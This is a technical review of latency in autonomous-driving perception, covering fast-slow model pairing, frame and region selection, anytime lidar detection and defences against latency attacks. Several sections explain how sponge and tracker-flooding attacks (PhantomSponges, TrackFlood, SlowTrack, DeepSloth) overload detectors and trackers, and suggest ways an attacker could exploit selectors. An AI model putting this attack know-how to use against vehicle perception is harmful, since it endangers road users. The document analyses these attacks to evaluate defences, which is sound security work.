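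A system that accepts delay still needs a rule for handling advice about a scene that has passed. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes an urban navigation system in which planning and control never wait for the VLM. Each request includes the timestamp of its camera image. When the answer arrives, the planner can follow it unchanged, switch to the closest path currently available, or treat it as a preference when choosing among current paths. If there is no valid answer, the planner continues alone and stops conservatively.

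Other designs pass on the large model's internal representation of the scene instead of its finished advice. *AutoMoT* (2026) takes 80 ms to compute this representation and 37 ms to choose an action. Reusing a stored representation cuts each step from 117 to 37 ms, and planning quality hardly changed when the representation was a second old. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) randomly varied the representation's age during training so that the fast model would learn to tolerate delay. It then tested the two models together in closed loop, where the car's actions affect what it sees next, using delays measured on consumer hardware. *SWIFT* (2026) has the slow model predict far enough ahead to cover both the interval between its updates and its own computing time.

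A system drives better when its fast part reacts to new information. *Beyond Planning* (2026) reports closed-loop tests with 100 ms of latency and progressively lower perception rates. A control path that took less than half a millisecond kept the driving score nearly constant. When the same network repeated its last command between updates instead, its driving collapsed at five updates per second.

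*Fast-Slow Evolutionary Occupancy Prediction via Controlled Dynamics* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a late result adds. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small blocks and labels each as free or as part of a car, a person, the road and so on. The fast model took 63 ms and scored 33.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true scene. The slow model took 217 ms and scored 38.3 when its delay was ignored. A slow result that was two seconds old and corrected only for the car's own movement scored 26.5, lower than the fast model. But the combined system, EvoOcc, which updates the old result using the fast model's newer ones, scored 38.9 with an average latency of 102 ms, even though it ran the slow model only once every five seconds. The late, detailed result was therefore useful in combination with the fast model's results, but not as a replacement for them.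 Most of the gain came from stationary surroundings, and on moving objects EvoOcc scored only about 2 points higher than the fast model.

Average latencies can mislead. The system in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) runs a fast model first, scores the path it proposes, and calls the VLM only if the score is low. It called the VLM in about 15% of scenes, and average latency fell from about 280 to 150 ms with a slightly better driving score. But in the difficult scenes, the car has to wait for both models in turn. *ASSCG* (2026) uses a learned switch between a fast and a slow planner and reduced average latency from about 350 to 270 ms. Both results come from a benchmark that requires only a single four-second path per scene, so a late path does not lower the score.

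Pairing also protects only against delay in the slow model. A crafted image reaches both models, so if the fast one relies on NMS and a tracker, the same frame can delay both.

### Predicting the running time

A system that knew in advance how long a frame would take could decide sensibly whether to wait for it. *Prophet*, the scheduler that Liu, Dong and colleagues built, makes this prediction partway through the computation. In a two-stage detector, it counts the regions that the first stage has proposed, since their number largely determines how long the rest will take. The predicted total is

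*t* = (*r* + *α*₁*p* + *α*₀) × *λ*

where *p* is the number of proposals, *r* is the average time of the steps that hardly vary, and *α*₁ and *α*₀ come from earlier runs. The factor *λ* adjusts for how fast the hardware is running at the moment, for instance when it is hot. For lane detectors, the formula has a squared term, because grouping lane pixels involves comparing them with one another. On recorded drives the predictions were 92 to 99% accurate.

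If a frame is predicted to miss its deadline, *Prophet* drops it before the compute-heavy second stage. It also makes programs that are ahead give way to those that are behind, so that all of them finish the same image at about the same time. *Prophet* thus combines waiting and dropping, because it still finishes frames that are predicted to be ready in time.

The main result is a 150 ms limit on the delay in combining the four programs' outputs on a workstation with four GPUs. This limit partly reflects a rule that discards any combined result later than 150 ms. *Prophet* reduced the discarded share from 5.4% to under 0.1%, or three results, but the longest delay in the published table is still 400 ms. With all the neural networks on a single GPU, the longest delay was 583 ms, and only 1,271 of 4,660 images reached the combining step. The system discarded 14.6% of those combined results,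 even with a looser limit of 200 ms. The delay is measured between successive combined results, so it shows how often the planner receives an update, not how old the update is. Liu, Dong and colleagues say the system is not meant for the highest levels of safety, since it guarantees nothing about the whole chain from sensing to control.

An attacker could exploit this prediction with an image that produces so many proposals that *Prophet* predicts an overrun and abandons the frame. A series of such images would leave the planner without detections.

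### When the backlog grows without end

All of these methods fail if the system insists on processing every frame and cannot keep up. Let frames arrive every *T* seconds and take *C* seconds each on one processor. If *C* is greater than *T*, the number of frames waiting grows by

1/*T* − 1/*C* per second

for as long as the overload lasts. At 30 frames per second and 100 ms per frame, 20 more frames join the queue every second. After ten seconds, 200 are waiting and the system is working on an image that is 6.7 seconds old. Forecasting cannot bridge such a gap, and the gap keeps widening.

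When processing times vary, whether the backlog grows without end depends on the average processing time. At 30 frames per second, a single frame that takes 600 ms puts the system 18 frames behind. If the other frames take 20 ms each, the system gains about 13 ms per frame and catches up within about a second and a half. If they take 30 ms, it gains only about 3 ms per frame and needs almost six seconds. A processor that only just keeps pace with ordinary frames therefore recovers slowly from even one slow input.

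With *n* processors working on different frames, the backlog grows only if *C* exceeds *nT*. Extra GPUs can therefore stop the growth, but they don't make any single result arrive sooner. They help less with tracking, because the tracker can't match a frame until it has the list from the previous one.

Real-time driving software usually handles slow inputs by skipping frames. *ADPerf* (2025) found two ways that existing systems deal with slow obstacle detection: a timer, and the frame dropping used in Apollo, an open-source driving system. It used Apollo's method in its tests because the timer needs separate tuning for each frame rate. Li and colleagues likewise let their detectors ignore frames that arrived during a computation. Accepting delay on one frame therefore means dropping others. For example, a car that waits 600 ms for a slow image and then processes the latest one skips the 17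 images in between.

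## The case for processing less data

A system can also meet its deadlines by giving the network less to process. It can skip frames that resemble the previous one, shrink the image, process only some regions, or drop points from a laser scan. Alternatively, it can use a network that produces a rough answer early and improves it while time remains, which engineers call anytime or imprecise computation.

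Processing less data reduces the computation before it starts, whereas a cutoff stops it partway through. If a detector needs 60 ms for a full-size image and the deadline is 33 ms, a cutoff stops it before it produces a result. Halving the image's width and height first leaves a quarter of the pixels, which the network can process in roughly 15 ms. The detector will probably still find the lorry ahead, but it may miss a child 80 metres away.

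### Fewer frames and smaller images

Processing 5 frames per second instead of 30 removes five-sixths of the work. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, tried this on recorded driving and counted the objects the system missed compared with processing every frame. The misses were concentrated in two periods, one when the car was steering sharply, so the whole picture shifted between frames, and one when pedestrians were walking close by. A fixed low rate can therefore fail when current positions matter most, and the lowest safe rate depends on speed and braking distance.

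Lower resolution mainly affects small and distant objects. In a simple camera model, an object of height *H* at distance *d* appears

*h* = *fH*/*d*

pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres. If a detector needs about 20 pixels to recognise a person, it can do so up to 85 metres away. Halving the resolution cuts that distance to about 42 metres.

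Cropping the image avoids this loss inside the chosen regions, which keep their full resolution, but the system needs a reliable way to choose them.

### How PP-DNN chooses frames and regions

Liu, Shin and colleagues' PP-DNN system runs three networks on the same camera images. One detects objects, one finds lanes, and one labels each pixel by what it shows (segmentation). A fusion step then combines the results.

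PP-DNN first decides whether a frame is critical, meaning that the networks should process it. It makes these checks in turn:

- whether too much time has passed since the last critical frame, or the traffic scene calls for special care;
- whether the frame differs enough from the previous one, which the system judges by shrinking both to 25 × 25 grey pixels and looking for a similarity score below 0.95;
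- whether a small, fast detector and tracker have lost more than one object, or the tracked boxes have moved too far.

The timer is needed because many small changes can add up without any two neighbouring frames looking different.

For each critical frame, PP-DNN draws either one rectangle around all the tracked objects or a separate rectangle around each. It can also reserve a region for traffic lights and signs. If more than half of the moving objects are pedestrians, it covers all the objects.

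Processing a smaller region does not always save much computation. PP-DNN's object detector, Faster R-CNN, enlarges small images before processing them, usually until the shorter side is 800 pixels. A 200 × 200 crop from a 1280 × 720 image contains 4% of the pixels but needs 62% of the computation, according to the formula from Liu, Shin and colleagues. Regions processed together must also all be the size of the largest. PP-DNN therefore predicts the number of calculations for each option and picks the one that needs the fewest.

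A dispatcher then distributes the frames. If a network has missed its deadline, the next frame goes to that network alone. A frame that shows a dangerous situation, such as a car cutting in, goes to all three. For other frames, the dispatcher skips any network that has fallen too far behind, for example by more than six frames if the limit is 200 ms.

Finally, a predictor fills the gaps between processed frames. It moves the boxes and segmented pixels according to the tracked objects' recent motion and reuses the last lane result unchanged.

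### What PP-DNN gained

Liu, Shin and colleagues tested PP-DNN on one GPU with two datasets of recorded driving, BDD100K at 30 frames per second and nuScenes at 12. They measured the share of frames that produced a fused result and the average delay from capture to fusion. They also measured completeness, the share of objects detected relative to running the same detector on every frame offline.

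| Version | Frames fused, BDD100K | Delay | Object completeness | Frames fused, nuScenes | Delay | Object completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all frames queued | 8.6% | 1,989 ms | 0.147 | 20.8% | 1,628 ms | 0.275 |
| Dispatcher only | 8.1% | 434 ms | 0.558 | 19.4% | 839 ms | 0.469 |
| Dispatcher and selector | 10.0% | 571 ms | 0.437 | 21.3% | 888 ms | 0.480 |
| Dispatcher and predictor | 73.2% | 276 ms | 0.477 | 49.7% | 611 ms | 0.479 |
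| Full PP-DNN | 62.5% | 349 ms | 0.422 | 48.0% | 632 ms | 0.483 |

The full system is much better than the baseline on every measure, but the selector, which chooses frames and regions, accounts for little of the gain. On BDD100K, adding the selector to the dispatcher made results later and less complete, though it let Faster R-CNN process 444 frames instead of 332. On nuScenes, it raised completeness by about 0.01 and added 50 ms of delay.

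Most of the reduction in delay came from the dispatcher, which skips outdated frames, and most of the extra fused frames came from the predictor. The segmentation network processed 322 frames of BDD100K, so at least four in five of the 1,642 fused results contained a predicted segmentation. These results support skipping outdated frames and predicting between new ones more strongly than they support cropping.

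Liu, Shin and colleagues' measurements do not establish their claim that PP-DNN meets the hard real-time requirements of autonomous driving. The average delay on BDD100K was more than ten frame intervals and the longest was 666 ms. The tests also used recorded video, so they could not show whether a car would have driven safely.

### Earlier deadlines for urgent regions

PP-DNN chooses what to process, but objects within a frame also differ in how soon the planner needs them. At 40 km/h, a car reaches a stopped van 15 metres ahead in about 1.4 seconds and a parked car 80 metres ahead in about 7 seconds. A network that processes the whole image has to process the parked car before it can report the van. Engineers call it priority inversion when less urgent work delays more urgent work.

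One remedy is to give each object its own deadline, equal to its time to collision. A laser scanner locates the objects, and software cuts the matching rectangles out of the camera image. If a distant object's picture is still waiting to be processed when the next frame arrives, the newer picture replaces it, so the network never processes both.

The network that classifies each rectangle is divided into stages, each with its own output. The first stage is mandatory and gives a rough answer, and the later stages are optional and usually improve it. The scheduler can switch to a more urgent object between stages, though it cannot interrupt a stage that is already running. It chooses how many stages *l*<sub>*i*</sub> to run for each object *i* so as to maximise

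Σ *R*<sub>*i*</sub>(*l*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected confidence in the answer after that many stages, with extra weight for urgent objects. No work on an object may continue past its deadline. The GPU can process several rectangles at once if they have the same size and are at the same stage, so the scheduler also groups them.

Since it does not know what will appear next, the scheduler can only plan within the current frame interval. If it finds the best plan for each interval, its total is at least

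1 / min(*L* + 2, 2*B* + 1)

of what a scheduler with perfect foresight could achieve, where *L* is the largest number of stages and *B* the largest group. With three stages and large groups, this guarantees only a fifth. In tests, a much simpler rule that always runs the most valuable group next performed about as well as the optimal plan.

The designers tested the method on recordings from Waymo's cars, using an embedded Nvidia computer. Processing a full frame took 350 ms on average. Processing only the rectangles took 105 ms, and removing repeats reduced this to 83 ms. Some frames still took longer than the 100 ms between frames, so the scheduler also needed the option of stopping early. With that option, almost no objects missed their deadlines, even when the interval between frames varied from 40 to 160 ms. Processing objects in order of arrival did much worse on those less than a second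 from collision.

An object counted as meeting its deadline if the first stage had finished, so the low miss rate shows that rough answers arrived in time. The test also measured how well the network classified objects that the laser had already found. *LiDAR Cluster First and Camera Inference Later* (2021) describes a related design that merges nearby laser clusters into "collision avoidance zones" and packs these into composite images for the camera network. Both designs depend on the laser, so an object that returns too few points to form a cluster gets no rectangle, however clearly it appears in the camera image.

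### Laser scans with less detail

Laser scanners add their own delay because a typical scanner takes 100 ms to complete a rotation, and most software waits for the full rotation. *StrObe* (Frossard, Suo and colleagues, 2020) avoids this wait by processing each sector of the scan as it arrives.

Using more points can also reduce accuracy. Merging nine scans increases the input from about 34,000 points to 300,000 and improves detection when the test ignores delay, but *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) found that the extra processing time reduced accuracy by more than the denser scan improved it. Much of the scene also stays the same from one scan to the next, so *SSCATeR* (2025) avoids repeating calculations on the unchanged parts.

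Anytime methods adjust the amount of work to the time available. Soyyigit, Yao and Yun's *Anytime-Lidar* (2022) skipped parts of the network when a deadline was close. Their next system, *VALO* (2024), divided the scan into slices and scheduled those instead. Their *MURAL* (2025) kept the whole scan but changed its resolution.

Detectors of this kind sort the laser points into a grid seen from above. Larger cells mean fewer cells to process but less detail. In one example scan, the points occupied 12,342 cells when the cells were 10 cm wide and 2,925 when they were 50 cm wide. When Soyyigit and colleagues trained a separate network for each cell size, accuracy fell only gradually as the cells grew. A network trained on 10 cm cells did far worse on larger ones.

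| Cell width | Accuracy, network trained for that width | Accuracy, network trained for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 12.8 cm | 96% | 79% |
| 16 cm | 93% | 41% |
| 20 cm | 89% | 18% |

*MURAL* trains one network on several cell sizes, because storing a network for every size would take too much memory on a small computer. It keeps a separate set of normalisation values for each training size. These values rescale the numbers passing between layers and take up little space. For sizes not used in training, the system estimates the values from those of the sizes on either side.

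For every scan, *MURAL* predicts the running time at each available resolution and selects the finest one that will meet the deadline. It adds up four parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>encoding</sub> + *L*<sub>sparse</sub> + *L*<sub>dense</sub> + *L*<sub>post</sub>

The encoding time can be predicted from the number of points. The running times of the dense layers and the post-processing vary little on ordinary scans, so *MURAL* uses the 99th percentile of earlier measurements as its estimate. The running time of the sparse layers, which skip empty cells, is the hardest to predict because it depends on both the number and the location of the occupied cells. *MURAL* therefore makes a quick pass to work out which cells will be occupied at each layer, without running the layers.

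*On Exploring Input Resolution Scaling For Anytime LiDAR Object Detection* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, July 2026) reported a test of this approach in a simulated driving system. The vehicle avoided collisions and did not stop unnecessarily when complex surroundings increased the processing load. This result is more relevant to driving than a detection score, because a car needs to avoid collisions without stopping whenever the street is busy.

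These predictions assume ordinary scans. If an attacker floods the post-processing step with false boxes, the 99th percentile is a poor guide to how long that step will take. Attacks on laser-scan detection exist, including SlowLiDAR, which Gu and colleagues list in their survey.

### Random resizing against latency attacks

Resizing an image can also disrupt an attack. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) studied a faint pattern that an attacker adds to every image to make a YOLOv5 detector produce thousands of false boxes. Their defence stretches or shrinks the image vertically by a random factor. This distorts the pattern, and because the factor is random, the attacker cannot tailor the pattern to one particular size.

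The largest improvement came from shrinking images to between 65 and 80% of their height, with the largest YOLOv5 model they tested under attack.

| Measure | Clean image | Attacked | Attacked, then shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate boxes entering NMS | 125 | 14,061 | 569 |
| NMS time | 1.1 ms | 11.2 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Total time | 17.8 ms | 28.4 ms | 17.8 ms |
| Share of original objects still found | 100% | 41.5% | 75.8% |

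NMS time fell by 90.18%, but total time fell by only 37%, and the detector still missed almost a quarter of the objects it had found in the clean images. Stretching the same attacked images to 105–120% of their height also cut NMS time, to 3.3 ms, so reducing the data is not the only reason the defence works. On the desktop GPU in this test, even the undefended detector finished within the 33 ms between camera frames.

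Schoof and colleagues did not test resizing on clean images, so they did not measure how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking, but some of their failed attacks give an indication. In those cases, the detector still found about 98% of the original objects without resizing, compared with 84 to 92% when the images were shrunk and 65 to 85% when they were stretched. A car that resized every frame would lose accuracy in this way on every journey to guard against a rare attack.

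The defence may also be weaker against an attacker who expects it. Gu and colleagues describe tests in a different setting, where a small device decides which images to send to a cloud service. Attackers who took the defences into account defeated all twelve image treatments, including random resizing and padding. Resizing also makes false boxes less likely but, unlike a cap on boxes, doesn't limit their number.

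### When the selector chooses wrongly

A system that selects its input has to estimate what matters before it has fully analysed the scene. In PP-DNN's similarity check, each grey pixel of the thumbnail covers an area of about 51 × 29 pixels in a 1280 × 720 image. The pedestrian 50 metres away in the earlier example would fill about a quarter of that area and barely change the similarity score. If the small detector misses the pedestrian, the system may process nothing new until the timer runs out. Even then, the pedestrian can fall outside the regions drawn around known objects.

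An attacker could exploit these rules. Flickering light could make each frame look different from the last, so the system would treat every frame as critical. False boxes in opposite corners would stretch a single region across the whole image. If the selector's detector uses NMS, a large number of boxes could delay the selection, which has to finish before the main networks start. Liu, Shin and colleagues did not test such attacks, so it is unclear how well they would work.

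Networks that stop early have a similar weakness if the network itself determines when to stop. Gu and colleagues report an attack on a text model that normally stops about halfway through its layers. The attack raised the average stopping point to layer 11.49. Retraining lowered it to between 6.1 and 6.4, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A scheduler that stops the network at a deadline prevents the extra delay, but the answer may be too uncertain to use.

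The losses are also harder to notice than those from a cutoff. When a cutoff abandons a frame, the software can detect that no result arrived and start a fallback. A detector that has processed a smaller image or a few regions returns a normal list of objects, with no sign that a distant pedestrian is missing. The perception system can report which areas it examined and at what resolution, so that the planner treats other areas as unknown rather than clear and slows down where the car's path crosses them.

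## The case for efficient networks with a fixed limit on work

Whether a network always meets its deadline depends on the most computation that any input can cause, although engineers often call a network efficient if it uses little computation on average. Suppose network A takes 30 ms on every frame, while network B takes 10 ms on nine frames in ten and 60 ms on the tenth. B averages 15 ms, so it would process an archive of recorded frames twice as fast as A. But in a car with a 33 ms deadline, B would be late on one frame in ten, while A would always be on time. An attacker who could make every frame take B 60 ms would make it miss every deadline.

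### Why early exits and token pruning leave a gap

An early-exit network stops at its first intermediate output that is confident enough. Vision transformers divide an image into patches called tokens, and token pruning drops the ones that seem unimportant so that the network spends no more computation on them. Both methods reduce the average amount of computation by letting it depend on the input, so an attacker who controls the input can increase it again.

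Gu and colleagues' survey describes several attacks of this kind. DeepSloth altered images so that early-exit networks lost 90 to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. In one test, a small device ran the first layers and sent any images it could not yet classify confidently to a cloud server. Under attack, the device sent at least 96% of images to the server, and average latency rose from 0.5 ms on one dataset and 7.4 ms on another to about 11 ms on both. Another attack, DeSparsify, stopped transformers from dropping tokens and raised the number of calculations by 44 to 100%. DeSparsify left the predictions unchanged, so a monitor that checked only predictions would have missed it.

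These attacks mostly restore work that the network would otherwise have skipped, so the full network's running time is a natural upper limit. If a developer buys hardware that can run the full network on time, an attack removes only the time saved by skipping work. The danger comes from planning around the average running time. If the full network takes 30 ms and early exits reduce the average to 15 ms, the developer can use the spare 15 ms for work that the car can do without, but not for another task with a hard deadline.

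### What ordinary pruning achieves

Ordinary pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little to a network's answers. The developer does this once, before release, so no input can undo it.

Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tested pruning as a defence against sabotaged training. In their scenario, a company pays someone else to train a model, and an attacker changes the training objective to

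*L*<sub>sponge</sub> = *L* − *λE*

where *L* is the ordinary error, *E* approximates the number of active neurons, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about that number. Training minimises the total, so it rewards the model for keeping neurons active. The finished model then uses extra energy on harmless inputs too.

Hasan and colleagues trained such models to recognise human activities from phone motion sensors, then pruned 10 to 50% of their weights or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons significantly reduced energy use and latency with little change in accuracy. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when it removed whole neurons rather than single weights.

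Pruning also made the unsabotaged models faster, so much of the benefit may come from the smaller network. The measurements came from a desktop computer with a powerful GPU, and some energy readings were so small that the software recorded them as zero. The study is therefore weak evidence about battery-powered devices, and it did not test slow inputs or establish a maximum running time.

Pruning also doesn't speed up the steps after the network. If pruning had halved the time for an ordinary photograph in the Jetson NX tests by Chen and colleagues, the slowest altered image would still have taken about 210 ms, down from 218, because NMS would have compared just as many boxes.

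### Training a detector to reject false boxes

NMS has fewer boxes to process when a detector produces fewer false ones. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains detectors to produce fewer false boxes using Underload, a form of adversarial training in which the developer attacks the network during training so that it learns to resist such attacks.

Underload first works out how many candidate boxes the hardware can handle. With *C* boxes, NMS finishes in time if

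*αC*²/*S* + *βC*/*B* < *T* − *T*<sub>backbone</sub>

where *S* is the speed at which the GPU computes overlaps, *B* is the bandwidth between the GPU and the main processor, and *α* and *β* are constants. *T* is the time allowed for a frame and *T*<sub>backbone</sub> is the time the network itself takes. The squared term dominates on small boards. On desktop GPUs, moving boxes to and from the main processor takes more of the time, which helps to explain why two attacks pushed even an A100, a data-centre GPU, past 33 ms.

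The training then alters images to raise the detector's score for whether a region contains an object. Wang and colleagues found that false boxes appear more easily on background such as road or sky than on real objects, so they concentrated the alterations there. The aim of the training is to bring the average number of boxes in attacked images below the hardware's limit.

On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. Versions of the detectors optimised for Nvidia hardware showed a similar recovery.

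| Detector and board | Ordinary image | Attacked image | Attacked image, after Underload |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| YOLOv5s, Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |

YOLOv8s hardly slowed down even without the defence, which fits the lower number of boxes that YOLOv8 can pass to NMS.

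Underload targets the average number of boxes, so it does not set a maximum. A single image can exceed the average, and a new attack may produce more boxes than the attacks used in training. Underload also makes the detector less accurate when there is no attack. On a dataset of everyday photographs, YOLOv5s fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on a standard detection score out of 100. On street scenes from the BDD driving dataset, it fell from 50.7 to 34.6. Under one of the attacks, Underload raised the BDD score from 4.7 to 26.5, but a car using it would lose almost a third of its detection score in ordinary driving.

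### Detectors without NMS

Detectors without NMS evaluate the same number of slots for every image, so their running time should not depend on what the image shows.

Wang and colleagues tested this with images containing up to 100 copies of the same object in a grid. The running times of two such detectors, DETR and RT-DETR, barely changed on either a desktop GPU or the Orin NX. The team tentatively concluded that these detectors avoid the weakness as long as the hardware can handle all their slots. The *TrackFlood* measurements support this for the detector alone, which took no longer to process attacked frames than ordinary ones.

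The tracker still has to match whatever the detector finds. Gu and colleagues designed the TrackFlood attack to exploit this. It changes pixels so that as many slots as possible exceed the confidence threshold. It also spreads the false boxes across the image so that each starts a separate tracked object, since boxes in nearly the same place may merge into one.

For each detector, they computed one fixed pattern in advance from recorded drives and added it to 593 other frames. The small version of the pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, which is hard for a person to see. The stress-test version allows changes of up to 32 levels. The table shows the typical slowdown of the detector and tracker together and the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline.

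| Detector and tracker | Slowdown, small change | Missed | Slowdown, stress test | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

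Trackers that spend most of their time on matching therefore met every deadline under the small change, but the margin was not large. At 16 levels, halfway to the stress test, YOLO26 with OC-SORT missed 69% of its deadlines.

Having few slots did not reliably protect the tracker. RT-DETR has only 300 slots, but it reports more objects on busy streets than the other two detectors. One version of the small pattern raised RT-DETR's output from 22.8 to 65.4 boxes per frame and more than doubled the tracking time. The detector takes up most of the total time, so the overall slowdown was only 22%.

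The attacker in these experiments knows the detector and can alter the digital image between the camera and the network. Many of the false boxes had labels such as chair, umbrella or dining table, so a car could remove them by discarding those classes before tracking. Gu and colleagues did not test an attack restricted to objects that belong on a road. Their experiments clearly show that the computation moves to the tracker, but they are weaker evidence of how often an attacker could overload a real car.

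### Where to place a cap

A fixed limit works only if it comes before the slow step. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the number of items entering a slow step, from emission caps, which limit the number of results leaving it.

Suppose an attacked image gives NMS 20,000 candidate boxes:

- with an emission cap of 300, NMS may compare about 200 million pairs before the software discards all but 300 results;
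- with an admission cap of 1,000, the software keeps the 1,000 most confident boxes and NMS compares at most about 500,000 pairs.

A cap on the number of results can save work if the program stops as soon as it reaches the cap. Keeping 300 boxes would then take at most about 300 × 20,000, or 6 million, comparisons. According to the survey, however, common implementations finish the whole computation before shortening the list. In text generation, a cap on output length also limits the number of computation steps, because each token the model produces requires another step.

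In the independent evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, lowering the Ultralytics emission cap from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes leaving NMS from 152–300 to 6–8, but this does not show that NMS ran faster. Ultralytics also has an admission cap, which limits the number of boxes entering NMS, but its default of 30,000 never takes effect because YOLOv5 can produce only 25,000 boxes.

An emission cap on the detector limits how many new boxes reach the tracker, but the tracker's list can still grow. In the earlier example, the list reached 3,000 objects despite a limit of 100 boxes per frame, which led to 300,000 comparisons. An admission cap of 100 listed objects would limit the comparisons to 10,000.

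### How TrackShield limits tracking work

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, placed such caps inside the tracker. ByteTrack matches objects in three rounds. It compares confident boxes with the list, then uses weaker boxes to find objects that are still unmatched, and finally checks objects that it has not yet confirmed. TrackShield caps both the boxes and the listed objects in every round. The caps come from the 99th percentile of ordinary frames, plus a 1% margin in the timing tests. For the main test video, they were:

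| Matching round | Listed objects | Boxes | Most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident boxes | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| Weaker boxes | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Unconfirmed objects | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The tracker therefore compares at most 564 pairs per frame, however many boxes arrive. Objects that do not fit under a cap stay on the list, and the tracker may consider them again later.

A monitor adds two controls. It measures six quantities, including the length of the list, its growth and the share of objects matched, and compares them with their recent normal levels. A single abnormal frame limits the tracker to 15 new objects. If three of the last five frames are abnormal, TrackShield also deletes objects that meet at least two of three conditions: being new, having few matches and having low confidence. The monitor uses counts instead of running times, so a processor slowed by heat does not trigger it.

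Gu and colleagues tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin against SlowTrack, the attack that fills the tracker's list.

| Condition | Average list | Tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Ordinary video, full TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
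| Attack, fixed caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The test used a 50 ms limit because the detector and tracker together took more than 33 ms even on ordinary video. It therefore does not show that this system could keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second.

The fixed caps alone achieved about 95% of the reduction in tracking time, yet nearly four frames in five still exceeded 50 ms. The published figures imply that an average frame took about 39 ms on ordinary video, 51 ms under attack with the caps alone and 45 ms under attack with the full system, so a difference of a few milliseconds was enough to bring most frames within the limit. The caps alone would also do worse in a longer attack, because they limit the number of comparisons but leave excluded objects on the list. Many of these objects never expire, so predicting their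 positions and sorting them take longer with every frame.

The full system avoids this by deleting objects, but it deletes real ones as well. Any newly detected object meets two of the three conditions at once, because it is new and has few matches, so TrackShield deletes all such objects while the alarm lasts. The objects already on the list gradually disappear too, and after about 130 frames only one or two remain in a scene that normally has about 20. Tracking so few objects accounts for part of the system's speed under attack.

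A separate accuracy test shows the same problem. The video contained 12,075 labelled object positions. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield's default setting, false reports fell to 36, but the tracker missed 12,047 real positions, or 99.8%. With a gentler deletion rule, it still missed more than 95%. Gu and colleagues present the system as a way to keep the tracker responsive, not to restore its accuracy, and argue that a prompt but degraded result gives a fallback the chance to act. This requires the planner to receive a signal that the alarm is active, because a nearly empty object list otherwise looks like a clear road.

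On ordinary video, TrackShield made tracking about a third slower, adding roughly 1 ms per frame. The tracking score fell only from 57.57 to 56.51 at the default setting, but to 17.43 at the most sensitive one. The survey's figures differ slightly but show the same pattern.

In six of the seven videos that Gu and colleagues tried, the attack worked and TrackShield made tracking 23 to 27 times as fast as it was without a defence. In the seventh, which had the most objects, the attack lengthened the list only from 41.5 to 50.2 objects and slowed the system by 6%. TrackShield still cut the list to 4 objects, which harmed tracking far more than the slowdown would have.

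Every compute-heavy step needs its own cap. Under attack, the version of BoT-SORT with an appearance network took 26.65 seconds per frame. TrackShield reduced this to 10.94 seconds, but the appearance network still took about 10.85 of those seconds because it examined every box before the caps applied.

The caps also came from ordinary frames of the same video used in the attack test, but a car would need caps that suit every street it might enter. Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs images with TrackShield in mind. Such an attacker could not exceed the 564 comparisons, but could target steps that the caps don't cover or set off the alarm so that TrackShield deletes real objects.

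### Real objects above the cap

The main objection to a fixed cap is that dense traffic can exceed it even without an attack. Wang and colleagues argue that no single value suits every use, because a high cap lets false boxes through and a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes.

Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simpler defence against TrackFlood. This defence caps the number of boxes passed from the detector to ByteTrack, keeping only the most confident ones. They counted how many detections on ordinary frames the cap kept.

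| Detector | Cap per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

With RT-DETR, a cap of 10 removed almost all of an 8% slowdown by discarding 58% of ordinary detections. This is a poor trade, because the small attack in this test caused no missed deadlines. A cap should help more against a larger attack, but Gu and colleagues did not repeat the stress test with caps.

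They also tried allowing only three boxes in each region of the image, which stops an attacker from scattering false boxes everywhere. This kept only 33% of RT-DETR's ordinary detections. Such a limit would most affect pedestrians waiting together at a crossing, because they occupy the same part of the image.

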